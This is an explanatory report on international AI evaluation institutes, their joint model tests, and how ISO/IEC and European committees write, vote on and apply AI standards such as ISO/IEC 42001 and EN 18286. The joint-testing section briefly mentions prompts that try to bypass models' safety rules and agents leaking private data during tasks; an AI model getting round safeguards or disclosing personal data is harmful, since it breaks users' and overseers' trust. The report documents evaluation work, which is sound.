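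The UK and US institutes, and later the network itself, dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator, a role it still held in 2026, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

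The new name describes the work fairly well, because the network had spent most of its time on how to measure models. It also suited the American position. NIST, which houses CAISI, promised that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network (NIST, 2026). A member with that aim can more easily stay in a group devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety. But members can agree on how to score a model without agreeing on what the scores are for, or that any score would show a model to be too dangerous.

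### The joint tests

The network's first joint tests were trial runs, meant mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could test the same thing and get comparable results.

The first joint testing exercise accompanied the San Francisco launch in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led it, and the testers used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text they supplied. Seemingly small differences in method affected the scores. So did the techniques testers used to run such a large model efficiently, which meant that two institutes could unknowingly test slightly different versions of it.

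The second test covered safety in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

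The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the graders both varied by language and type of harm. A language model and human reviewers both judged the answers, and they did not always agree. Some problems came from the prompts, because a literal translation can lose the cultural detail that makes a request harmful. The human reviewers also needed clearer instructions. A lower score in one language could therefore result from weaker safeguards, a poor translation or unreliable grading.

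In the third test, published in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, the network moved from chatbots to agents, which plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers took tasks from public benchmarks and used both open and closed models. They focused more on problems of method than on ranking the models, so the results give little evidence about which agent is safest.

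The United States helped lead the first test but is missing from the participant lists that Australia and the UK published for the second and third tests. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* reports ten participating countries, one more than those lists include.

Korea and Singapore then ran a smaller test of their own. The third exercise had suggested that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. In Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the two institutes tested whether agents could complete ordinary multi-step tasks, such as those in customer service or human resources, without leaking data. They had to assess completion and leakage separately, because an agent can complete its task and still reveal something it should have kept private.

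### Why the method has to come first

The Korean and Singaporean test shows what would go wrong if a committee set a pass mark too early. In a hypothetical case, a company asks its agent to email a manager a summary of the team's leave for next month. The agent's source file gives medical reasons for some absences. The agent sends the right dates but writes "surgery" next to one name.

Whether this is a leak depends on what company policy and privacy norms entitle that manager to know, and those norms vary from country to country. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that agents can fail to understand the sensitivity of the data, privacy norms and the audience. Graders can also misjudge these factors, and the institute warns that human and automated graders may reach different verdicts because they interpret the task and its context differently.

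Suppose a standard said that an agent shall leak sensitive data in no more than 5% of tasks. One laboratory runs 100 tasks, has people grade the records and finds eight leaks. Another gives the same records to an automated grader and finds three. The agent fails in the first laboratory and passes in the second for the same behaviour, so its maker would naturally choose the second.

For that 5% to mean anything, the committee would have to define a leak, fix the tasks, and specify who grades them and how to check the grader. It would also need rules for the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, since all of these can change what the agent does. The committee could write the method itself, as a test-method standard, but somebody would still have to try it in several places to see whether the results match. The institutes are well placed to do this because they have the staff, the computing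 power and colleagues who work in other languages.

None of this applies to a management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no level of performance for a model.

### The network's first guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then choose benchmarks that fit. They should also check whether the leading models already score close to the maximum, and whether a model may have seen the questions in training.

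In its most useful passage, the network addresses the problem from the joint tests by separating how a model produces its answers from how they are scored. Every model should be scored with the same criteria, marking guide and graders. An automated grader also needs checking against human judgements on a representative sample.

The choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt should stay fixed if the aim is to learn how models respond to it. To find the most a model can do, evaluators may have to adjust the prompt for each model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. They call this work capability elicitation. It matters most for dangerous abilities, where a weak test could make a model look safer than it is. The network asks evaluators to record each change and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the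 test was fair.

The guidance reads like a draft standard in places, but it has no pass marks and nobody has to follow it. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results, and it excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It mostly leaves agents for later, though the third joint test was about them. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) puts agents at the top of the list for the next round.

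The text builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, which the network credits throughout. NIST had already said in February that the members' consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The method therefore passed from a national agency to the international group rather than starting at a summit. This is common in standards work, where whoever brings the first good draft tends to shape the result.

### What the institutes can and cannot compel

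Most of the institutes have no legal power to make a company hand over a model, delay its release or repair it. Their access depends on voluntary agreements with companies. At Bletchley, leading developers and a group of governments agreed to cooperate on testing new models. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major models before and after release. The EU's AI Office is the exception in the network, because the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

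An institute without such powers can still test any open-weight model without asking the developer, which is one practical reason to use these models in joint exercises. It can also publish its methods and findings, and privately tell a developer about a flaw before the public encounters it. Companies have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and better relations with governments, but they can stop whenever those reasons weaken.

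On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to give the models to the UK institute until US authorities had tested them, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the UK institute.

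The US government had already influenced model releases at home. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request about the UK and that American developers could again share models with the UK before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal left companies free to cooperate again but gave the UK no right to access their models. The network's coordinator still needs a company's consent to access the models that matter most, and in practice it may also need the US government's.

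## How a committee writes and approves an AI standard

The testing network's guidance cannot become an international standard unless someone proposes it to a standards committee. The obvious choice is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Its member countries would then comment and vote on the text, probably over about three years. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which merged several older rulebooks, sets out this procedure. SC 42 has had to follow the new edition since 5 October 2026, according to a circular from ISO (2026).

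### The national route

Someone in Britain who wants to influence SC 42 usually starts by joining BSI's AI committee. According to BSI's *ART/1*, the committee is the UK's mirror committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21, and it also produces some national standards. Once its members settle the UK's position on a draft, BSI casts one vote, which counts the same in SC 42 as any other country's.

BSI can also send the same person to an SC 42 working group, where experts write the text. Experts take part in a personal capacity, so one may argue for a clause that BSI later votes against. ISO/IEC recommend that experts keep their national body informed, so that such disagreements are known early.

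Each country chooses how far to take part. A participating member must vote on proposals and drafts and contribute to meetings. An observing member can comment and attend, but votes only on the last two drafts. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. If a mirror committee cannot agree, or lacks the expertise to judge a draft, the Directives encourage the country to abstain. A participating member that neither votes nor abstains gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks.

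### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Text | Who acts | Time allowed | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides | Two-thirds in favour, and enough countries offering experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group writes | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Participating and observing members comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
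| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC staff correct and publish | 6 weeks | |
| Review | Published standard | Committee confirms, revises or withdraws | Within 5 years for a first edition | Committee decision |

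National bodies, the committee's secretariat, other committees and outside organisations with the closest kind of liaison with SC 42 can all propose a standard. ISO lists 26 of these outside organisations, including the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO. The network of testing institutes is not among them, and an AI summit cannot propose a standard. A government that wants to turn a summit promise into a standard therefore has to persuade its national body, or an organisation such as the OECD, to propose it.

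The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the proposal. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five countries that voted yes must also name experts to do the work. A popular proposal can fail because too few countries have experts available, though the proposer may ask for another four weeks to find them.

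ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, went through a year of preparation before it became a project. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019. The committee approved a justification study, an extra step for management system standards, in April 2020, and the project plan that October.

The working group then writes until its members agree on a text. In the committee stage that follows, countries have their main opportunity to change the substance. The secretariat compiles their comments within four weeks, and the committee must respond to each one. If countries still disagree widely, the working group revises the draft and circulates it again, which can happen several times. The chair may skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, though the Directives advise against it where it would harm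 consensus or quality.

At the enquiry stage, countries outside SC 42 can also vote. BSI's process includes a period of public comment as well. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, a final draft usually follows, which countries can only accept or reject. A draft that fails the enquiry vote may be revised, published as a less demanding kind of document, or dropped.

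The comment and voting periods up to the final vote total at least 34 weeks. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from its project plan to publication in December 2023, so writing the text and dealing with comments must have taken most of the time. Under the 2026 rules, a project has 36 months to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for a full standard. ISO and IEC staff automatically cancel a project that misses the deadline or has not reached the enquiry stage six months before it.

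From May 2027, committees will also set a "stability date" for each standard, until which they expect its text to stay the same. They must decide before the stability date whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. Confirming it can extend the date by up to 12 years, which seems very long for AI, but a committee can start a revision at any time.

### How a committee deals with an objection

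Under the Directives, sustained opposition on a substantial issue counts against consensus only if it comes from an "important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus and decides case by case which interests count as important.

Suppose a draft standard requires companies to keep their AI agents' activity logs for two years. Two countries and a privacy group object that the logs contain personal data, and ask for a limit of thirty days. They repeat the objection at a minuted meeting, so it could count as sustained opposition. If the committee's leadership thinks the objectors are too marginal to count, it records their view and carries on. Otherwise it has to try in good faith to resolve the dispute.

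A likely compromise is that each company shall set a retention period and record its reasons. Both sides can accept this, but the standard no longer contains a number. Such compromises are one reason standards often require a company to have a rule without specifying what the rule should be.

If no compromise works, the leadership can still advance the draft. When it is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of participating members may decide. Objectors can appeal, and they can also try to defeat the draft at the enquiry stage, where the vote count alone decides the outcome, so a chair who advances a disputed draft risks having it rejected.

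### Counting the votes

A draft can meet one ISO/IEC threshold and miss the other. If 30 participating members vote on an enquiry draft and 21 approve, it has 70% support and passes the two-thirds test. But the nine votes against are 30% of the total, above the 25% limit, so the draft fails. If ten other countries also vote yes, the share against falls to 22.5% and the draft passes. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against that lack technical comments.

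Large countries have more say in approving European Standards, though CEN and CENELEC use different formulas (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes, with weights running from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the five largest countries. CEN requires 55% of the voting members to be in favour, and they must represent 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.

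Suppose all 34 members vote, and only Germany, France, Italy and the UK vote no:

| Rule | Votes in favour | Second test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (if these 34 were the only voters, all participating members) | 30 of 34, or 88% | 12% against; the limit is 25% | Passes |
| CENELEC | 30 of 34 | 296 of 412 weighted votes, or 71.8%; needs 71% | Passes |
| CEN | 30 of 34 | 348 million of 628 million people, or 55.4%; needs 65% | Fails |

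The four opponents have 45% of the population but only 28% of CENELEC's weighted votes. This matters for AI because JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC. Each of its projects has one of them as its lead and follows that organisation's voting rules. The committee can switch the lead by a simple majority if it thinks the content belongs with the other organisation, which could change the outcome of a close vote.

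For standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the EU AI Act, CEN-CENELEC counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for only those in the European Economic Area, which here means the EU, Norway and Iceland. Both counts give the same results in the example above, but when they differ, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* gives priority to the EEA count. The EEA members' approval is enough to adopt a standard. If they reject one that the full membership has approved, the technical committee and then the technical boards look for agreement. If they find none, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. The UK can therefore vote on standards for the AI Act, but the EEA members can overrule the full membership.

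### How an international text becomes a European one

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN, revised in 2001, lets the two organisations share work instead of writing separate standards on the same subject. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier versions signed in Lugano and Dresden.

Before starting a European Standard, the European bodies check whether a published international text would meet the need. If none would, they can offer the project to ISO or IEC. The international committee then writes the draft, and the European members vote on it separately at the same time. Under the voting rules above, the draft could become an international standard and still fail the European vote. SC 42 set up a group in October 2022 to consider which JTC 21 projects the two committees could develop jointly under the Vienna Agreement.

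No country has to adopt an ISO/IEC standard, but once the full membership of CEN or CENELEC has approved a European Standard, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, normally within six months. This includes BSI, which remained a member after Brexit.

This probably explains why BSI's records list the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as withdrawn on 25 March 2026, without giving a reason. The most likely replacement is a European edition of the same text. BSI had already withdrawn its editions of several other SC 42 standards, including the one on AI risk management. The entry does not mean that ISO and IEC have withdrawn ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Adoption in Europe would not make the standard sufficient for the AI Act, and the Commission has judged that it does not meet the Act's quality management requirements.

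### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The first three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and nearly all of them leave an important decision to the organisation.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role in relation to AI and what affected groups expect; set the limits of its management system | Which products and departments to include |
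| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the policy's content |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people; choose controls; set objectives | Which risks are acceptable, and what to aim for |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How much to spend and what skills staff need |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans; repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due | How often to repeat them |
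| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and have management review it | What to measure and how |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving | Which corrections to make |

An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data quality, the life cycle of an AI system, information for users and relations with suppliers. The organisation must compare its measures with this list and explain which controls it has included or left out. It may leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, so two companies that follow the standard can have quite different safeguards.

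Clause 9 is mostly about how well the management system works, despite its title. The annex comes closer to addressing a model's performance, through a control on verification and validation. The organisation has to define how it will test an AI system and specify the test criteria, but the standard does not supply any criteria.

Suppose one bank requires its AI fraud detection model to catch 95% of fraudulent payments in testing, and another requires only 60%. Both can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if they can justify their targets, run the tests, keep records and act on failures. A customer could not tell from conformity alone which model was better.

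The standard's scope is too wide for a single accuracy figure, because the same text has to suit a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a company that trains chatbots. The standard can still improve performance indirectly, for instance by making a company test a model it would otherwise have released unchecked. How much performance improves depends on the targets the company sets.

### SC 42's current programme

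SC 42 had published six documents by December 2020 and 45 by April 2026, according to ISO and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Some are standards that contain requirements or guidance, and others are reports that only give information. Diab, the committee's chair, counted 35 active projects in 2024.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such an assessment but gives little detail on how to do one. ISO/IEC 42005 covers when to carry it out, whom to involve and what to record. It sets no requirements, and organisations decide for themselves how much harm is acceptable.

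The committee is also revising ISO/IEC 22989, its terminology standard, to cover agents. The 2022 edition defines an AI agent broadly, as anything automated that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts towards its goals. That could include a robot vacuum cleaner. By 2026, people mostly used the word for software that plans a long task, uses other programs and sometimes directs further agents. Someone writing a rule about oversight needs terms for each of these activities. The Directives give priority to standards that others depend on, and 22989 is clearly one of them.

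Much of the remaining work concerns testing and reliability. BSI's list includes a general overview of AI testing, published in November 2025, and a document on verification and validation that was awaiting approval in June 2026. Guidance on the risks of generative AI was being drafted. Other projects cover reliability assessment, benchmarking, synthetic data and how people and machines work together. No title in the part of the list that BSI displays refers to the dangerous capabilities that ministers discussed in Seoul.

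### Is consensus too slow for AI?

SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 two years before ChatGPT's release and published the standard a year after. AI developers now release new models every few weeks, so a standard that takes three years to write may describe technology that few people still use.

A committee does not have to produce a full standard. It can instead publish a technical specification, which can contain requirements but skips the enquiry stage. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote in an eight-week ballot. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority, but ISO and IEC withdraw it after six years unless it becomes another type of document. A technical report also needs a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations.

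SC 42's technical specifications have taken about as long as ISO/IEC 42001, or longer. The specification on measuring how well AI classifies things took three years from the committee's decision to hold a ballot in October 2019. The one on controlling automated AI systems also took about three years, and the one on explaining AI decisions took almost five, from October 2020 to September 2025. The shorter procedure removes a vote, but the experts still have to agree on what to write. The explainability project would almost certainly have missed the new 36-month deadline. Automatic cancellation should force committees to choose narrower subjects, although it may also end projects that were slow because they were difficult.

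Another response is to start with a better draft. Under the new adoption process, which replaces the old fast track, an approved outside organisation can submit a finished document that fills a gap in the committee's programme. The document goes to the enquiry vote and, if it passes without needing immediate changes, straight to publication. This could save years, but it gives the original authors more influence, because they have made most of the choices before other countries see the text. NIST's "zero drafts" are a milder version, intended to give a committee a fuller text to start from.

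Companies can also use a draft before the standard is final. A working group's last draft can be published as a technical specification while the committee works on a full standard, and anyone who reads the enquiry draft can begin to prepare, although a late change could make some of that preparation useless.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 held up fairly well when chatbots arrived because it contains almost nothing about how a model works. A test method would have become outdated much faster. The Directives offer a partial solution for standards that need frequent changes. The committee can ask for the technical management boards of ISO and IEC to appoint a maintenance agency, or it can publish the standard as a database. SC 42 could set the rules for running and reporting a test, and let the agency replace the questions as models improve.

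## How a voluntary standard gains force

A voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid when someone a company depends on, such as a large customer, an insurer or a regulator, asks for it. The strongest route is citation in law, which the EU AI Act uses for AI systems that could seriously harm people.

### Certification and accreditation

A company that wants to show it follows ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, since ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. Its auditors read the company's policies and records, then interview staff and examine a sample of projects to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company has to deal with any serious failure before it gets a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits during that time.

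Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so a lenient auditor can win business. Accreditation is meant to limit this. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, checks that a certification body is competent and impartial. It sends assessors to watch some audits, and it can suspend or withdraw its approval. Each EU country may have only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it.

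ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. In February 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision on harmonised standards for accreditation itself. The last check is still peer review among national accreditation bodies, which have reasons to stay on good terms with one another. Accreditation is also optional for most certificates. A certifier without it can still sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a careful buyer also looks for the accreditation mark.

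### Customers, insurers and courts

A customer can write a standard into a contract, which then binds the supplier to it like any other term. A bank that buys AI tools from forty suppliers may ask them all for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because auditing each supplier itself would cost far more.

Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public authority that names a standard in a tender must add "or equivalent" and accept a bidder who proves that its product meets the need in another way. Proving this takes time and may not convince the authority, so many bidders probably prefer to follow the standard.

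Insurers can refuse cover to companies that ignore a standard, or charge them more. American fire insurers did much to establish electrical safety standards in the 1890s, when they funded the testing laboratory that became UL. They had many fires to learn from, but insurers have much shorter records of losses caused by AI, so it is hard to tell whether following a given AI standard reduces claims.

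In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. The injured person's lawyers can compare the company's conduct with a recognised standard. Following the standard helps the company's defence but does not guarantee success, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless. An American court did so in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few other owners supplied them.

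The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption. Legislators can reward companies that follow a voluntary text. A 2025 Texas AI law offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised one.

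### World trade rules

Since 1995, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has required governments that regulate a product to base their technical rules on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the rules match the standard, other governments start by presuming that the rules do not restrict trade unnecessarily.

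Peru used the agreement to win a case against the EU in 2002. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly off Europe and North Africa. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species, including the one Peru exported, if they added a word or two to identify the type. The standard was voluntary, but the EU had to change its binding regulation.

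AI cases would be less straightforward. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a medical scanner that contains AI, but an online chatbot may fall under the looser rules for services. Enforcement has also weakened, because the WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. And a government can argue that an international standard does not suit its aim, as the EU in effect has with ISO/IEC 42001.

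### How the AI Act uses standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. For example, a law can require that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on, while a standard gives the dimensions of the cylinder used to test those parts. CEN-CENELEC teach new committee officers that legislation sets the goals and voluntary standards describe how to reach them.

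The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry opened in September 2025, the European Commission explained the procedure:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular articles of the law. It sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matched the final text.
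2. JTC 21 writes the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months.
3. The Commission assesses whether each finished standard meets the request and gives the protection that the Act requires.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It can exclude parts of the standard from the legal effect.
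5. Anyone who follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.
6. A member state or the European Parliament can later make a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

When a regulator challenges a company, the presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Suppose an authority suspects that recruiters cannot properly oversee a tool that ranks job applicants. If the provider followed a cited standard on human oversight, the authority has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. If it did not, the provider has to make its own case that its design is good enough. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so following a standard on human oversight proves nothing about the quality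 of the training data. An annex to each cited standard lists which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

Companies can comply without harmonised standards, but they have good reasons to use them. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call them the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing, about their preparations. For some biometric systems, a cited standard can also save the cost of an outside assessment. A provider that has fully applied the relevant standards may assess its own system, but otherwise it generally has to use a notified body, an assessor approved by a national authority. Providers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring tools, assess themselves whether or not they follow a standard. A clear standard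 is especially valuable for these systems because no outside assessor checks them before they go on sale.

A manufacturer that reads only a standard's title can miss restrictions on its citation. The UK kept a similar system after Brexit, and a machinery notice drafted by the UK government (2026) lists a standard for high-pressure water jet machines but withholds the presumption of conformity for four safety requirements, partly because the standard does not fully address the ergonomics of the controls.

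If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act. Following them also brings a presumption of conformity. A provider that chooses another method has to justify it as at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to ignore than a harmonised standard. One condition for using this power, that the standards have missed their deadline, has already been met. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use the power at that stage, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. It valued the industry and social consensus behind standards, and officials would also have had to produce the technical content that JTC 21 was struggling to agree on. The Commission has also proposed adding common specifications to other product laws, including those on machinery and batteries (Council of the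 EU, 2025).

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The European bodies look first for an international text they can use, so ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission assessed the standard and found it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in its idea of risk and in the aim of the management system.

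ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation considers it in relation to its own objectives. Under the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the provider has to consider harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its business objectives.

Suppose a company finds that its recruitment tool ranks women slightly too low for certain jobs. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it has to assess the effect on applicants, but it may decide the risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, it has to remove or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. It cannot justify keeping the flaw on the grounds that customers like the tool or that fixing it would delay a release.

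The aims also differ. ISO/IEC 42001 serves the organisation's own goals, whereas the system in Article 17 is meant to keep a provider compliant with the Act. That system must cover thirteen things, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, reports of serious incidents and communication with authorities. Because ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations of every kind, there is no reason for it to explain how to report an incident to a European regulator.

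A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has still done part of the work of complying, since it should already have audits, records and people responsible for AI. But the Commission was probably right to refuse the presumption of conformity. Otherwise authorities would have had to disprove the compliance of a company that had only met criteria it had chosen itself.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

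JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first AI Act standard to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The British edition was available by 24 July, when BSI announced it in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

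The standard gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites it. Some accounts give October as the standard's publication date because they mean the date it was cited. Any restriction on the presumption of conformity would be in the decision, so a provider needs to read the decision's entry for EN 18286 as well as the standard.

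EN 18286 covers governance, control over an AI system's life cycle, and documentation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, took part from the start and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC expects the standard to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 sets no level of performance for the product. The AI Act's requirements for the system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and the standards for those are late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". In Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, EN 18286 is an ordinary voluntary standard, useful mainly to companies that sell to the EU.

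### What the drafts lacked

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. The June 2025 request gave them until August, and they missed that deadline too (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). An extension of about two months was unlikely to be enough, because a public enquiry alone can take longer.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre had reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The committee had some warning of what the Commission wanted, because in 2024 the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* had described the characteristics expected of the standards.

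The officials used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed. It asks for:

- wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- tests that others can reproduce and that allow objective verification of compliance
- requirements for a product's design and properties, not for the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

The last criterion fits EN 18286 awkwardly, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. The first two are reasonable, but the AI Act makes them very hard to satisfy, for example through its robustness requirement.

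### Testing for "appropriate" robustness

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness is roughly the ability to keep working well when something goes wrong, such as an error in the input or an unexpected change in the surroundings. The law does not give a number, and a single number could hardly suit uses as different as border control, exam marking and medical devices.

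Suppose a hospital wants software that finds fractures on X-rays. In testing, the software finds these shares of the fractures:

| Images | Fractures found |
|---|---|
| Clear images from a modern scanner | 94% |
| Slightly blurred images | 91% |
| Images from an old portable scanner | 83% |
| Heavily blurred images | 74% |

Whether this is robust enough depends on facts outside the software. The last result hardly matters if the hospital's staff retake every badly blurred image, and the third result may matter most if the emergency department relies on portable scanners. The answer also depends on whether a doctor checks every image and how many fractures doctors would miss without the software.

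JTC 21 could set a fixed limit that any laboratory could check, for example that performance may fall by no more than five percentage points under difficult conditions. But a fall from 99% to 94% multiplies the missed fractures by six, while a fall from 70% to 65% increases them by only a sixth, and both would meet the limit. A recruitment tool would also need completely different difficult conditions, since image blur is irrelevant to a written job application.

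Another option is to let each provider choose the conditions and the limit. This works for every kind of system, but it allows the arbitrary choices the checklist is supposed to prevent. For example, a provider could test its system only on slightly blurred images and report 91%.

A compromise would regulate how the provider chooses. The provider would have to work out which conditions the system is likely to meet in use, test the difficult ones, set and justify a limit before seeing the results, and report everything. An auditor could check each step, and another laboratory could repeat the tests. The standard would still leave open whether 83% is good enough on a portable scanner, because better measurement cannot settle how many missed fractures patients should have to accept.

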